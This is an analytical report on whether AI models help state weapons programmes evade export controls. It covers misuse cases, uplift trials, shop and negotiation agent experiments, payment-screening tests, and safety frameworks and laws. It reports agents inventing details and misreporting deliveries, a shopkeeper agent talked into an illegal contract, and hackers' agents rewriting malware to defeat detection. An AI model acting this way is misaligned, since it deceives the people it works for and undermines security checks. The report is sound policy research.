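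Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic published technical traces for many of its hacking cases, which other security teams can look for in their own records, but it published none for the Moscow office. The press reports on the weapons and procurement cases rely on the company's account. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how its safeguards and its competitors look, which is a reason to treat its judgements with some care but not to dismiss the cases.

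Developers also cannot see what happens on other people's models. The Chinese researcher who built the jamming software ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and the Yemeni cell had already built an offline simulation toolkit that a ban would not affect. In the chikungunya case, the researchers normally reached Claude through a platform that hid its users' location. Its operators set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and they returned within days of a ban. The platform also used a service that did not retain the text of conversations, so Anthropic had little to read even when requests went to its own models. A weapons program that wanted secrecy could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

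No one has compared these users with similar people working without AI. Anthropic's evidence that Claude helped the Moscow office is its description of the clerical work Claude took over. Russian importers were already using the grey-market channel the buyer asked about, so AI may have saved the office many hours without getting anything into Russia that would not have arrived anyway.

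## What controlled tests show about evaders and screeners

No published experiment seems to have compared illicit buyers who use AI with similar buyers who don't, so it is unclear whether a buyer who gets a quote with a model's help would have got it anyway. Researchers have gone further with fraud. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether language models will run an advance-fee scam on a marketplace, cites earlier experiments on automated phishing and scam phone calls. Results on fraud may not apply to procurement, because a scammer needs only one careless victim among thousands, while a weapons program may need one of the only three firms that make a pump to agree to sell.

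Tests of other tasks still help, because some of them involve finding suppliers, agreeing on a price or spotting a suspicious payment.

### Why a control group matters

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of AI help with dual-use biology. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

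Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6 percent) in the group without AI, a difference well within chance. The gap was wider for growing cells, which 68.8 percent managed with AI and 55.3 percent without. If the researchers had watched only the AI group, they might have credited the chatbot for the novices' success at growing cells, even though more than half of those without it also succeeded.

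A result like this doesn't prove that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the data fit anything from AI cutting success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though its range of plausible values also included a reduction. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the best reading is probably that AI helped modestly.

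In the part of the trial closest to procurement, participants had to choose the materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner, but asked for the right materials about as often as the other group, because the models frequently suggested wrong ones. Engineers in a state weapons program would catch more of these mistakes than the undergraduates did. But they would also face questions from suppliers, whereas the trial's stockroom had no reason to check who was ordering.

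Hong and colleagues also asked participants how useful they thought AI was. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. So users' and observers' opinions of AI's usefulness are not a safe measure of uplift.

### AI agents that run shops and make deals

Much of a purchasing agent's work, such as finding sellers, comparing quotes, agreeing on a price and tracking orders, would be the same in a lawful business. Early models did this work erratically. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did well. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it treated orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived and failed to stock the machine. It then looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing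 the business.

Simulations of this kind usually measure success in money. *AutoVend* (2026) instructs an agent to maximise its net assets over 180 simulated days. This measure suits a shop, but a weapons program would overpay for a pump it couldn't get elsewhere, as Pakistan did.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) moved the task into the real world. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. In a second phase, Anthropic used the newer Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and added better tools, including a web browser for comparing suppliers. By December 2025 the AI shopkeeper was reliably finding items and setting sensible prices, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before answering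 a customer.

The shopkeeper could not make payments itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. People also delivered the goods and filled the shelves. A procurement network that used such an agent would need people for the same jobs.

The office staff also fooled the shopkeeper easily. It accepted one employee's unsupported claim that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI "chief executive". Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a type of contract that US law has banned since 1958. Both the shopkeeper and the AI chief executive were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them about the law. The chief executive also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026),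 a survey of trials like this one, lists manipulation among the weaknesses that Project Vend exposed.

The shopkeeper was a seller, so this weakness could matter more for suppliers than for evaders. A manufacturer that used a similar agent to answer enquiries could lose the sales engineer who notices that an order makes no sense. It could then miss suspicious orders even if the buyers used no AI. Anthropic suspects that the problem came from training models to be helpful, and it added no special defences, so a company that did could get better results.

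Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used models as both buyer and seller in each sale. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell or buy, and each received a budget of $100. Claude agents then traded for them in a chat channel, with no human involvement until the employees met to swap the goods. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of them, it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. Across the four markets, Opus got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference.

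Project Deal shows that agents can find a trading partner and agree on terms in ordinary language without supervision. But the participants were all colleagues who wanted to trade, and none had a reason to refuse a sale. Anthropic compared one model with another, not with employees haggling for themselves, so the experiment can't show whether agents do better than human buyers.

One agent also made up details about its life, writing that it had just moved into a new home. This was harmless in a conversation about spending a day with a colleague's dog, but an invented detail in a letter to a pump manufacturer might contradict the rest of the cover story. A careful network would therefore have someone read the letters before sending them, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

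### What models refuse to do

In *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*, a RUSI briefing from February 2026, Blazakis tested whether models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would refuse to help with terrorist fundraising and money laundering. He sent each model two requests. All three refused both, so they gave no uplift on those requests.

Blazakis calls this testing rudimentary, and six answers can't establish much. Even if the six requests were a random sample of all the overtly criminal requests users might make, a model that complied with 39 percent of such requests would refuse all six about one time in twenty. The requests were also much more open about their purpose than real ones would be. Blazakis points out that a group like Hamas would pose as a charity. A buyer's requests for quotes look even more innocent.

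A larger test had worse results. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, put requests about weapons, including explosives and firearms, to a range of models. The models refused fully in 57 percent of responses. In another 15 percent they began by refusing and then supplied the content. About a third of all responses contained usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Two open models whose safety training had been removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

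These numbers describe the models' answers and don't measure what anyone could have done with them. In the biology trial, people using models with no safety classifiers finished no more often than the control group, so a model could comply often and still provide little uplift. A low compliance rate doesn't guarantee safety, because a weapons program could switch to an open-weight model.

### Tests of payment screening

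Two experiments by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested AI for detecting money laundering. (The bank is unrelated to the US export-control bureau, also abbreviated BIS.) Both experiments used artificial data because nobody has a complete record of which real accounts are criminal.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* tested whether institutions would catch more money laundering if they analysed payments together. The first phase, which ended in 2023, used simulated data for 29 financial institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. Across several arrangements, joint analysis found up to three times as much laundering as the existing method, in which each institution applies fixed rules to its own customers, and produced up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. A second phase, meant to test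 the idea in the real world, was still under way in July 2025.

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run with the Bank of England, looked at a single country. The team generated a year of transactions for 1.8 million artificial accounts and planted 2,000 laundering schemes that followed ten patterns. It trained models on seven patterns and withheld the other three to test how well the models detected new ones. It compared banks using only their own customers' data, a payment system using data on transfers between banks, and banks combining their own data with the payment system's risk scores.

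| Laundering patterns | Illicit accounts found by banks alone | By the payment system alone | By banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New to the model | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The report's headline 26 percent improvement on unseen patterns is a rise from 33 to 41 percent, or eight percentage points. Even with the payment system's help, banks still missed most of the accounts involved in new schemes. Aurora's results look much better partly because the comparison was easier. Hertha gave banks working alone machine learning too, so its figures come closer to showing the benefit of sharing information by itself.

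Hertha's team also tried models that looked for unusual behaviour without learning from past cases. These models found only 5 percent of the accounts in new schemes, and more than nine in ten of their alerts were false. This is discouraging for using such tools against weapons programs, because there are few confirmed cases of proliferation financing to train on. A bank could train its software on ordinary laundering instead, but weapons procurement may look different.

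The payment system's information helped most with schemes that spread money across many accounts at different banks. It was much less useful for schemes that used few accounts and mixed several payment methods. A program that buys one specialised machine through one front company would probably look more like the second kind. Iran's shadow banking, with its many companies, fits the first kind better, but most of that money crosses borders and moves between businesses. Hertha left out cross-border payments and company accounts, as well as the sanctions lists and ownership records that real banks use.

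The rarity of procurement networks is another problem. About 1 percent of Hertha's accounts were illicit, and its models flagged 1 percent of all accounts, so a system that found 49 percent of the illicit ones was wrong about roughly half of those it flagged. Procurement networks are far rarer than that. If a hypothetical bank had a million accounts and 20 belonged to such a network, a detector with the same hit rate and false alarm rate would catch about ten of them and also flag about 5,000 innocent customers. Cutting the false alarms by 80 percent, as Aurora did at best, would still leave investigators about 1,000 innocent customers to check.

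Arnold recommends that governments pool transaction data, with names replaced by codes, in a national security "data enclave". The two projects give some support to pooling, though neither tested it against an opponent who adapts. The three patterns that Hertha's team withheld were new to the software, but the team had designed them in advance, and no launderer was changing his methods according to which transfers got through. Arnold expects evaders to use AI to adapt in this way.

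### Classifying goods and spotting false documents

Licensing offices have less experience with AI than banks do. But a tool like the South Korean classification system that Brockmann and Héau describe is fairly easy to test, because researchers can compare its answers with experts' classifications of the same items.

The same kind of test works for customs codes, but a good score can be misleading. Asking a model to choose the right code for an accurate description measures how much it would help an honest exporter. An evader usually knows what the goods are and wants to know whether a false description will pass, which depends on the officer and the inspection as much as on the code. A customs officer sees only the description the exporter wrote. A model that scores 95 percent on accurate descriptions could do much worse on false ones, because a false description may perfectly match the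 wrong code.

Tests of forged documents have a similar weakness. Researchers can mix genuine and AI-made documents and measure how accurately people or software tell them apart. But if half of the documents are fake, people look much harder than a customs officer who may go months without seeing a forgery. Tests that show a single image also differ from a trade officer's work, since an invoice comes with a packing list, a bill of lading and sometimes the goods.

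Arnold recommends that banks use AI to search trade documents for contradictions. If forgers use AI to remove the contradictions, as he expects, the banks' software would mainly catch people who still forge documents by hand. An experiment could test whether screeners catch more forgeries when they can also check outside records, such as the carrier's log. Two groups would see the same forged documents, but only one would have the outside records.

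### How to measure procurement uplift directly

A direct test would need buyers, suppliers and screeners. The buyers should be experienced purchasing staff, because weapons programs use professionals, who would probably gain less from AI than novices would. Researchers would randomly assign half of the buyers a capable model and half ordinary office software and the internet. Each buyer would try to obtain a fictional product on a fictional control list while hiding the customer's identity. Using invented goods and rules would keep the study from producing a manual for real evasion.

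People who have worked in export sales could play the suppliers, and former licensing or bank compliance staff could play the screeners. Neither group should know which buyers have AI. Most of the enquiries they receive should come from honest customers, so that the researchers can count how many of these customers they turn away. Otherwise a supplier could get a perfect score by refusing everybody.

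Because AI could help both sides, half of the screeners should also get AI tools, which would create four combinations of buyers and screeners with and without AI. If buyers with AI do well only against screeners without it, their success may be due as much to the limits of screening without AI as to the model's abilities. The experiment should also run for several rounds, with each side learning between rounds which attempts got through. A single round would repeat the weakness of the payment tests, in which the other side never adapted.

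The study would record whether the supplier agreed to ship the right product, how many hours the buyer spent, and whether a screener discovered the hidden customer or linked the order to another from the same network. If AI halved the buyer's hours but also made orders easier to link, using it might leave the network worse off.

Detection is the hardest outcome to measure. The table gives the number of attempts each group needs for an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The rates are invented, and the smallest match the exposure per attempt in the earlier model of how networks get caught.

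| Outcome | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Attempts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase succeeds | 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| Purchase succeeds | 5% | 10% | About 435 |
| Network exposed | 0.5% | 0.25% | About 9,400 |

A trial as large as the biology one, with about 77 people in each group, could barely detect a doubling from 20 to 40 percent and would probably miss a doubling from 5 to 10 percent. Each buyer could make several attempts, but one person's attempts resemble each other, so the study would need more attempts than the table suggests. Measuring a change in a 0.5 percent chance of exposure would take thousands of attempts, which would be hard to run with human suppliers.

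Researchers could run as many attempts as they liked with AI agents as the suppliers, but Anthropic's AI shopkeeper accepted customers' claims without evidence, and simulated suppliers like that would make the buyers look better than they are. Keeping human suppliers and giving the screeners extra time for each file, so that they catch more networks, would be more realistic. The detection rates would be too high, but the ratio between the rates for buyers with and without AI might still be informative.

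## How safety frameworks and laws treat the acquisition of weapons materials

The capability thresholds that leading AI developers have published mostly concern people trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, and they cover purchasing, if at all, as one step in that work. None was written with a state's purchasing agents in mind. Usage policies, the rules a company sets for its customers, come much closer to covering illicit procurement, and older sanctions and export laws already apply to some of it.

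### Capability thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. "Obtain" is the only word in either threshold that refers to acquisition. Read literally, it covers getting the weapon itself, though buying the ingredients would surely count as part of creating one. The description of the people helped does not fit a state purchasing office well, because such an office can draw on trained engineers.

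CB-2, the higher threshold, concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, which could describe a small state program. The steps Anthropic lists are designing, validating, formulating and spreading the agent, and they do not include acquisition. The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic introduces it with "including, as relevant". But CB-2 is based on the idea that scarce expertise is the main barrier, so help with buying equipment would do little to move a model towards it.

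An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to covering procurement than version 3.4 does. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs", and it covered nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 contains no such threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes the CB-2 threshold before May 2026 as concerning "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic called the later change a clarification. The 2025 threshold was about weapons development, so it is unclear whether help with purchasing alone would have counted.

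States also appear in one other row of version 3.4, on automated research. Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where AI that replaced top research teams could upset the balance of power, and recommends safeguards strong enough to stop users "backed by top-tier states". For now, it tests only whether models can automate AI research itself. Nothing in the table covers nuclear weapons or missiles specifically. Anthropic deals with nuclear risk partly through a classifier, software that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. It announced the classifier in August 2025 after working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

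OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, also leaves acquisition out of its threshold definitions for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" level when it gives meaningful help to novices trying to create known threats, and the "Critical" level when, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI included nuclear and radiological weapons among its tracked risks in 2023, but the 2025 version moved them to a list of research categories, which have no formal thresholds. The description of the nuclear and radiological category includes speeding up access to a nuclear threat without detection, which is closer to covert procurement than anything in the thresholds.

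The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving low- to medium-resourced actors enough help in set scenarios to raise the expected harm to a severe scale. Whether help with acquisition counts depends on the scenarios. The threshold is probably not meant to cover a government that can pay well above the list price, as Pakistan did.

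A threshold still affects people it was not written for, because once Anthropic judges that a model has reached CB-1, it applies its stronger safeguards to all users except trusted ones it exempts. A state chemist who asked that model about nerve agents would run into the same classifiers as a student. A colleague in purchasing who asked only for the price of a reactor vessel probably would not trigger them.

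### Usage policies

Developers' usage policies are much more explicit. Anthropic published a new policy on 8 October 2026, which takes effect on 12 November according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Until then, the version described in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) applies, which dates from 15 September 2025.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from illegally acquiring weapons or getting around "licensing or export controls" to acquire or transfer them. A separate rule forbids acquiring biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, "their precursors or delivery mechanisms", which include missiles that carry such weapons. It explicitly covers enrichment and the production of fissile material (the material that sustains a nuclear chain reaction). These rules apply to any user, novice or state, although Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different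 terms with some government customers.

The older wording already covered much of this. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* preserves a clause against circumventing "regulatory controls to acquire weapons or their precursors", which does not mention export controls. Anthropic says that most of the 2026 changes clarify existing rules and that the update draws on misuse it saw during the past year, including in weapons development. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that the new text explicitly covers guidance and control software, weapon components and the arming of drones. These are closer to the work of the Yemeni missile cell and the Russian drone team than to that of the Moscow purchasing office.

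The purchasing office case shows where the wording is still uncertain. The export-control clause applies to weapons, and a magnetometer isn't one. The rules on enrichment or precursors might apply if a buyer wants it for a nuclear program, but the Moscow buyer's goods had no known link to such a program. Anthropic also bans breaking "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". A Russian who evades European controls may not be breaking Russian law, so on a narrow reading that clause might not cover him. The ban on users in Russia did apply. According to Business Today, the company has since clarified that the regional ban extends to some entities that people in an unsupported country own or control.

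Other clauses in Anthropic's policy cover the methods of procurement rather than its purpose. Users may not create or buy falsified documents, including government documents and financial records, which would cover a forged end-user certificate. They also may not set up fake organizations to mislead people about their origin. Anthropic wrote that rule with fake news sites in mind but applies it to both commercial and political deception, so it could plausibly cover a front company with an invented website. It is less clear whether the rule covers a real intermediary that doesn't disclose its customer.

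OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban weapons "development, procurement, or use", for both conventional weapons and nuclear, chemical or biological ones. They also ban illicit goods and services. OpenAI includes procurement in these rules for users but does not mention it in the thresholds for its models.

Under its usage policy, Anthropic can warn a customer or slow down, suspend, or close their account, whereas a capability threshold affects the safeguards for everyone who uses the model. The two overlap somewhat, because Anthropic's recommended safeguards for CB-1 include quickly detecting and acting on breaches of the usage policy.

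### The EU code and the American state laws

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Oxford-based research centre GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for the frontier-AI laws of California and New York. Of these, the European text has the broadest wording on acquisition.

The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must assess their most capable models for a short list of risks, including enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The code defines this risk to include making it much easier for malicious actors to carry out the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" of such weapons or related materials. Because the definition covers acquiring materials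 as well as weapons, help with buying controlled equipment or chemicals could count.

The code does not specify whether a malicious actor must be a novice, and it does not obviously exclude government agencies. Much of the definition concerns lowering "barriers to entry", which applies better to newcomers than to a program that has been buying abroad for 20 years. The rest concerns increasing the impact an actor could achieve, which fits an established program better. A signatory could therefore assess procurement by states under the code, but the code does not require a test specifically for procurement.

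California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risks as the law defines them. One of these risks is a model giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but the definition does not mention acquisition. It also requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Help with buying parts for a centrifuge plant might contribute to such an incident, but years earlier and through many other people's decisions. Anthropic says it handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, so its scaling policy should not be read as its full response to the law.

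New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it after it passed to bring it close to California's law. Like that law, it concerns help with creating or releasing these weapons rather than help with purchases for them. Neither law mentions missile programs.

| Text and version | Acquisition | Actor in mind | Nuclear weapons | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's thresholds, July 2026 | "Obtain" in CB-1; absent from CB-2's list | People with basic training; a well-resourced team | No specific threshold | No |
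| OpenAI's thresholds, April 2025 | Absent | Novices; experts | Research category only | No |
| Google DeepMind's threshold, September 2025 | Implied at most | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | Named, with export controls | Any user | Yes | Yes, as delivery mechanisms |
| OpenAI's usage policies, October 2025 | Named as procurement | Any user | Yes | Only as weapons in general |
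| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Named, including materials | Malicious actors | Yes | Not by name |
| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | Absent | Not specified | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | Absent | Not specified | Yes | No |

### Acquisition as a stage in biological tests

Developers already test whether AI models can help with acquisition for biological weapons. OpenAI divides the path to such a weapon into ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing the agent), formulation and release, and has reported models' scores for each stage. Separate scores show researchers where a model helps, while a single overall score could hide the difference between excellent advice on one stage and useless advice on another.

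In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then had them complete a task for each of the five stages. GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant. Current models are far stronger, but acquisition tests still usually measure the quality of written answers, as this study did, and none of its participants tried to place an order.

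Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial that focused more directly on acquisition. According to the model's system card (May 2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which included every step to having the weapon, not only obtaining materials. Plans from participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while plans from those with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Each group had only around ten people.

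That figure fell below the level that Anthropic had decided would show a significant added risk, but it was too close for the company to rule the risk out, and Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards as a precaution. It also weighed knowledge tests, expert red-teaming (experts trying to get dangerous help from the model) and tests of single steps, including whether a model could defeat the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. That is probably the closest any developer's tests come to measuring whether a model could get past an export compliance office, although the DNA check concerns what the customer has ordered more than who the customer is.

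Dividing a weapons program into stages also helps estimate how much difference better purchasing could make. If a program must succeed at every stage, and the stages are independent, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages at a hypothetical 50 percent each, that is about 3 percent. Perfect help with acquisition would double it to about 6 percent. If the program already had an 80 percent chance of acquiring what it needs, perfect help would raise the overall chance by at most a quarter, because the higher a stage's present chance of success, the less there is to gain from improving it. The calculation leaves out time, and a state program that is likely to get its parts eventually may care more about getting them two years sooner.

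The published biology tests are a useful precedent for the method, but none involved a real supplier. No developer has published a comparable acquisition test for nuclear or missile programs.

### What sanctions and export law already reach

Many sanctions forbid supplying services as well as goods, so they can apply to AI assistance even though governments did not write them with AI in mind. US rules bar American companies from providing most services to North Korea or Iran without a licence, whether an employee or a computer does the work. American companies also may not deal with people and firms on the Treasury's blocking list, wherever they are, or with companies at least half owned by blocked persons. There are exceptions, notably for ordinary personal communications over the internet.

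Civil penalties for breaching US sanctions do not require intent. A developer that gave a North Korean procurement office access to a model could be liable even if every answer was harmless and the office had lied about its location. The Treasury considers a company's precautions when it decides how heavily to punish a breach, which gives developers a reason to screen their customers. The procurement office can be liable too, because causing someone else to breach US sanctions is an offence.

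A middleman can get around sanctions more easily than a direct customer. A trading company in Dubai that no government has sanctioned may lawfully use an American model for its correspondence. Supplying the service becomes unlawful if the developer knows or has reason to know that it is really for Iran, but an ordinary request for quotes gives the developer no reason to know this.

Export law also covers technical assistance, which in the European Union includes advice, training and the passing on of skills, whether in person or electronically. A provider needs authorisation if the authorities have told it that the assistance relates to listed dual-use items that are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. If the provider already knows this, it must notify the authorities. Member states may extend the rule to unlisted items. An AI company that advises on a listed machine could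 be covered by these rules, but only if it knows, or the authorities tell it, what the machine is for.

American rules go further by barring US persons from knowingly supporting foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities in the cases the rules specify, even when no American goods are involved. Support includes freight forwarding, financing and performing services that may assist those activities. A company can't safely ignore strong signs, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that its service would support such work. If an investigator at an AI developer read a briefing like the Moscow buyer's, but about a missile plant, the company would have that knowledge and would have to stop helping. A developer that never saw the briefing might not have the knowledge that triggers the ban.

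American export controls generally exclude published information, and much of what chatbots tell people comes from published sources. That weakens the case for treating each answer as an export of technology. The exclusion doesn't affect sanctions on services, so a company that compiles a price list for a sanctioned customer can't defend itself by showing that the prices were already public. No court seems to have decided how any of these rules apply to a model's answers.

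The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed export controls on certain closed-weight AI models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) and new limits on chips. In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce it. *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, adds that the department issued guidance the same day that could still bring some AI-related transactions under licensing requirements.

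### The June 2026 restrictions

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to them without a licence. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, describes a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered any destination and any "foreign person", including those inside the United States. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and notes that it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees.

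Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the restrictions by 1 July without ever explaining them to the company.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, but Business Standard reports that he cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Anthropic believed that officials had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways around them. None of these accounts mentions weapons procurement, so the episode is not evidence that the government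 thought the models helped illicit buyers.

Anthropic objected to the process as well as the decision. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* quotes the company as accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary security reviews of advanced models before release. Because the department withdrew its restrictions within three weeks, no court ruled on whether it had the power to impose them.

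The order shows that the department was willing to treat access to a model running on an American company's computers as an export, and that it could cut off that access within hours. It could in principle do the same to a model it considered too useful to weapons buyers. A licence requirement based on nationality would suit that purpose badly, because it would shut out a Canadian engineer but not an American middleman working for Iran. The Moscow buyer was already barred from Claude and gained access anyway. Older models would also remain available, and a buyer hardly needs the newest one to write a request for quotes.

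## Capability threshold or separate monitoring

Developers and governments could handle AI help with weapons procurement in four ways. A developer could include it in a capability threshold for state weapons programs, give it a separate threshold, or instead rely on usage monitoring and ban the accounts it catches. Governments could leave the problem to customs, banks and sanctions authorities, which already pursue procurement networks, and require AI companies to report what they see.

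Anthropic came closest to the state-program option with a threshold it added in March 2025, but its current policy has no equivalent. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor use under usage policies that mention export controls or procurement. Arnold's recommendations fit the last option best. He addresses them mainly to regulators, cloud companies, banks and international bodies, and never asks a developer to test its models for purchasing skills. No developer, government or research group seems to have proposed a threshold for procurement alone.

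### Four practical tests

A developer that wants a capability threshold must be able to measure a model's ability to assist illicit procurement before release. The model must add something to what trained staff can already do with ordinary software. Someone must be able to tell illicit use from lawful trade. Crossing the threshold or raising an alarm must lead to a response that makes illicit purchases harder.

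| Option | Measurable before release? | Gain over staff and ordinary software? | Distinct from lawful trade? | Response that would help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a state-program threshold | Partly, with a test for each stage | Plausible for a whole program, unproven for buying | Often for weapons science, rarely for buying | Yes for weapons science, little for buying |
| Threshold for procurement alone | Not with any published test | Unproven beyond saved hours | Rarely | Little, because it would fall on every importer |
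| Usage monitoring and bans | No need | No need | Sometimes, with outside information | Yes, against accounts the developer can see |
| Customs, banks and sanctions authorities | No need | No need | More often, using licence refusals and intelligence | Yes, including against buyers who use no AI |

Monitoring and enforcement respond to what a buyer does, so they don't require measuring how much AI improved the buyer's abilities. Anthropic could ban the Moscow purchasing office without knowing how many hours Claude had saved it.

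OpenAI uses stricter criteria to decide which dangerous capabilities to track. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the risk should be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". A capability must meet all five, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. The three areas that qualified in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

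OpenAI has not published an assessment of procurement against these criteria, but procurement would probably not meet them all. The risk is plausible, since a buyer in Moscow has already used a model this way. A nuclear weapon would certainly cause severe harm, though any one purchase contributes little to building one. The risk could in principle be measured, but nobody has done so. "Net new" is the hardest criterion to meet, because clerks and brokers have done this work for decades. The harm is also not instantaneous, because a program buys over years and officials have time to interrupt it, although they can rarely recover a machine once it has arrived. OpenAI could at most put procurement among its research categories, which The Decoder describes as areas with limited understanding or inadequate tests.

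Developers have been quicker to measure other military skills. In 2026 Anthropic built tests of whether models can locate people from fragments of information and do weapons engineering, such as designing a drone to strike a moving target. A simulation can score whether the drone hits, but it is much harder to simulate whether a sceptical seller will agree to supply a pump.

### The case for a threshold

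There is a good argument for including procurement in a capability threshold, though nobody seems to have published it in full. Existing thresholds mostly depend on whether a model supplies missing expertise, but a state may already have the scientists and lack the parts. Iraq's centrifuge team had learned enough by 1990 to use most of what it bought. A model that found a willing seller might help such a team more than one that explained enrichment. A developer that tested only a model's scientific knowledge would miss its ability to help with procurement.

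Autonomous agents strengthen the argument. The Yemeni missile cell that Anthropic caught ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. A purchasing office could divide enquiries, company records and payments in the same way. When security software recognised the malware of hackers whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers' agents rewrote it and kept trying until it passed. A procurement network that revised its cover story after every refusal would be harder to catch with fixed rules.

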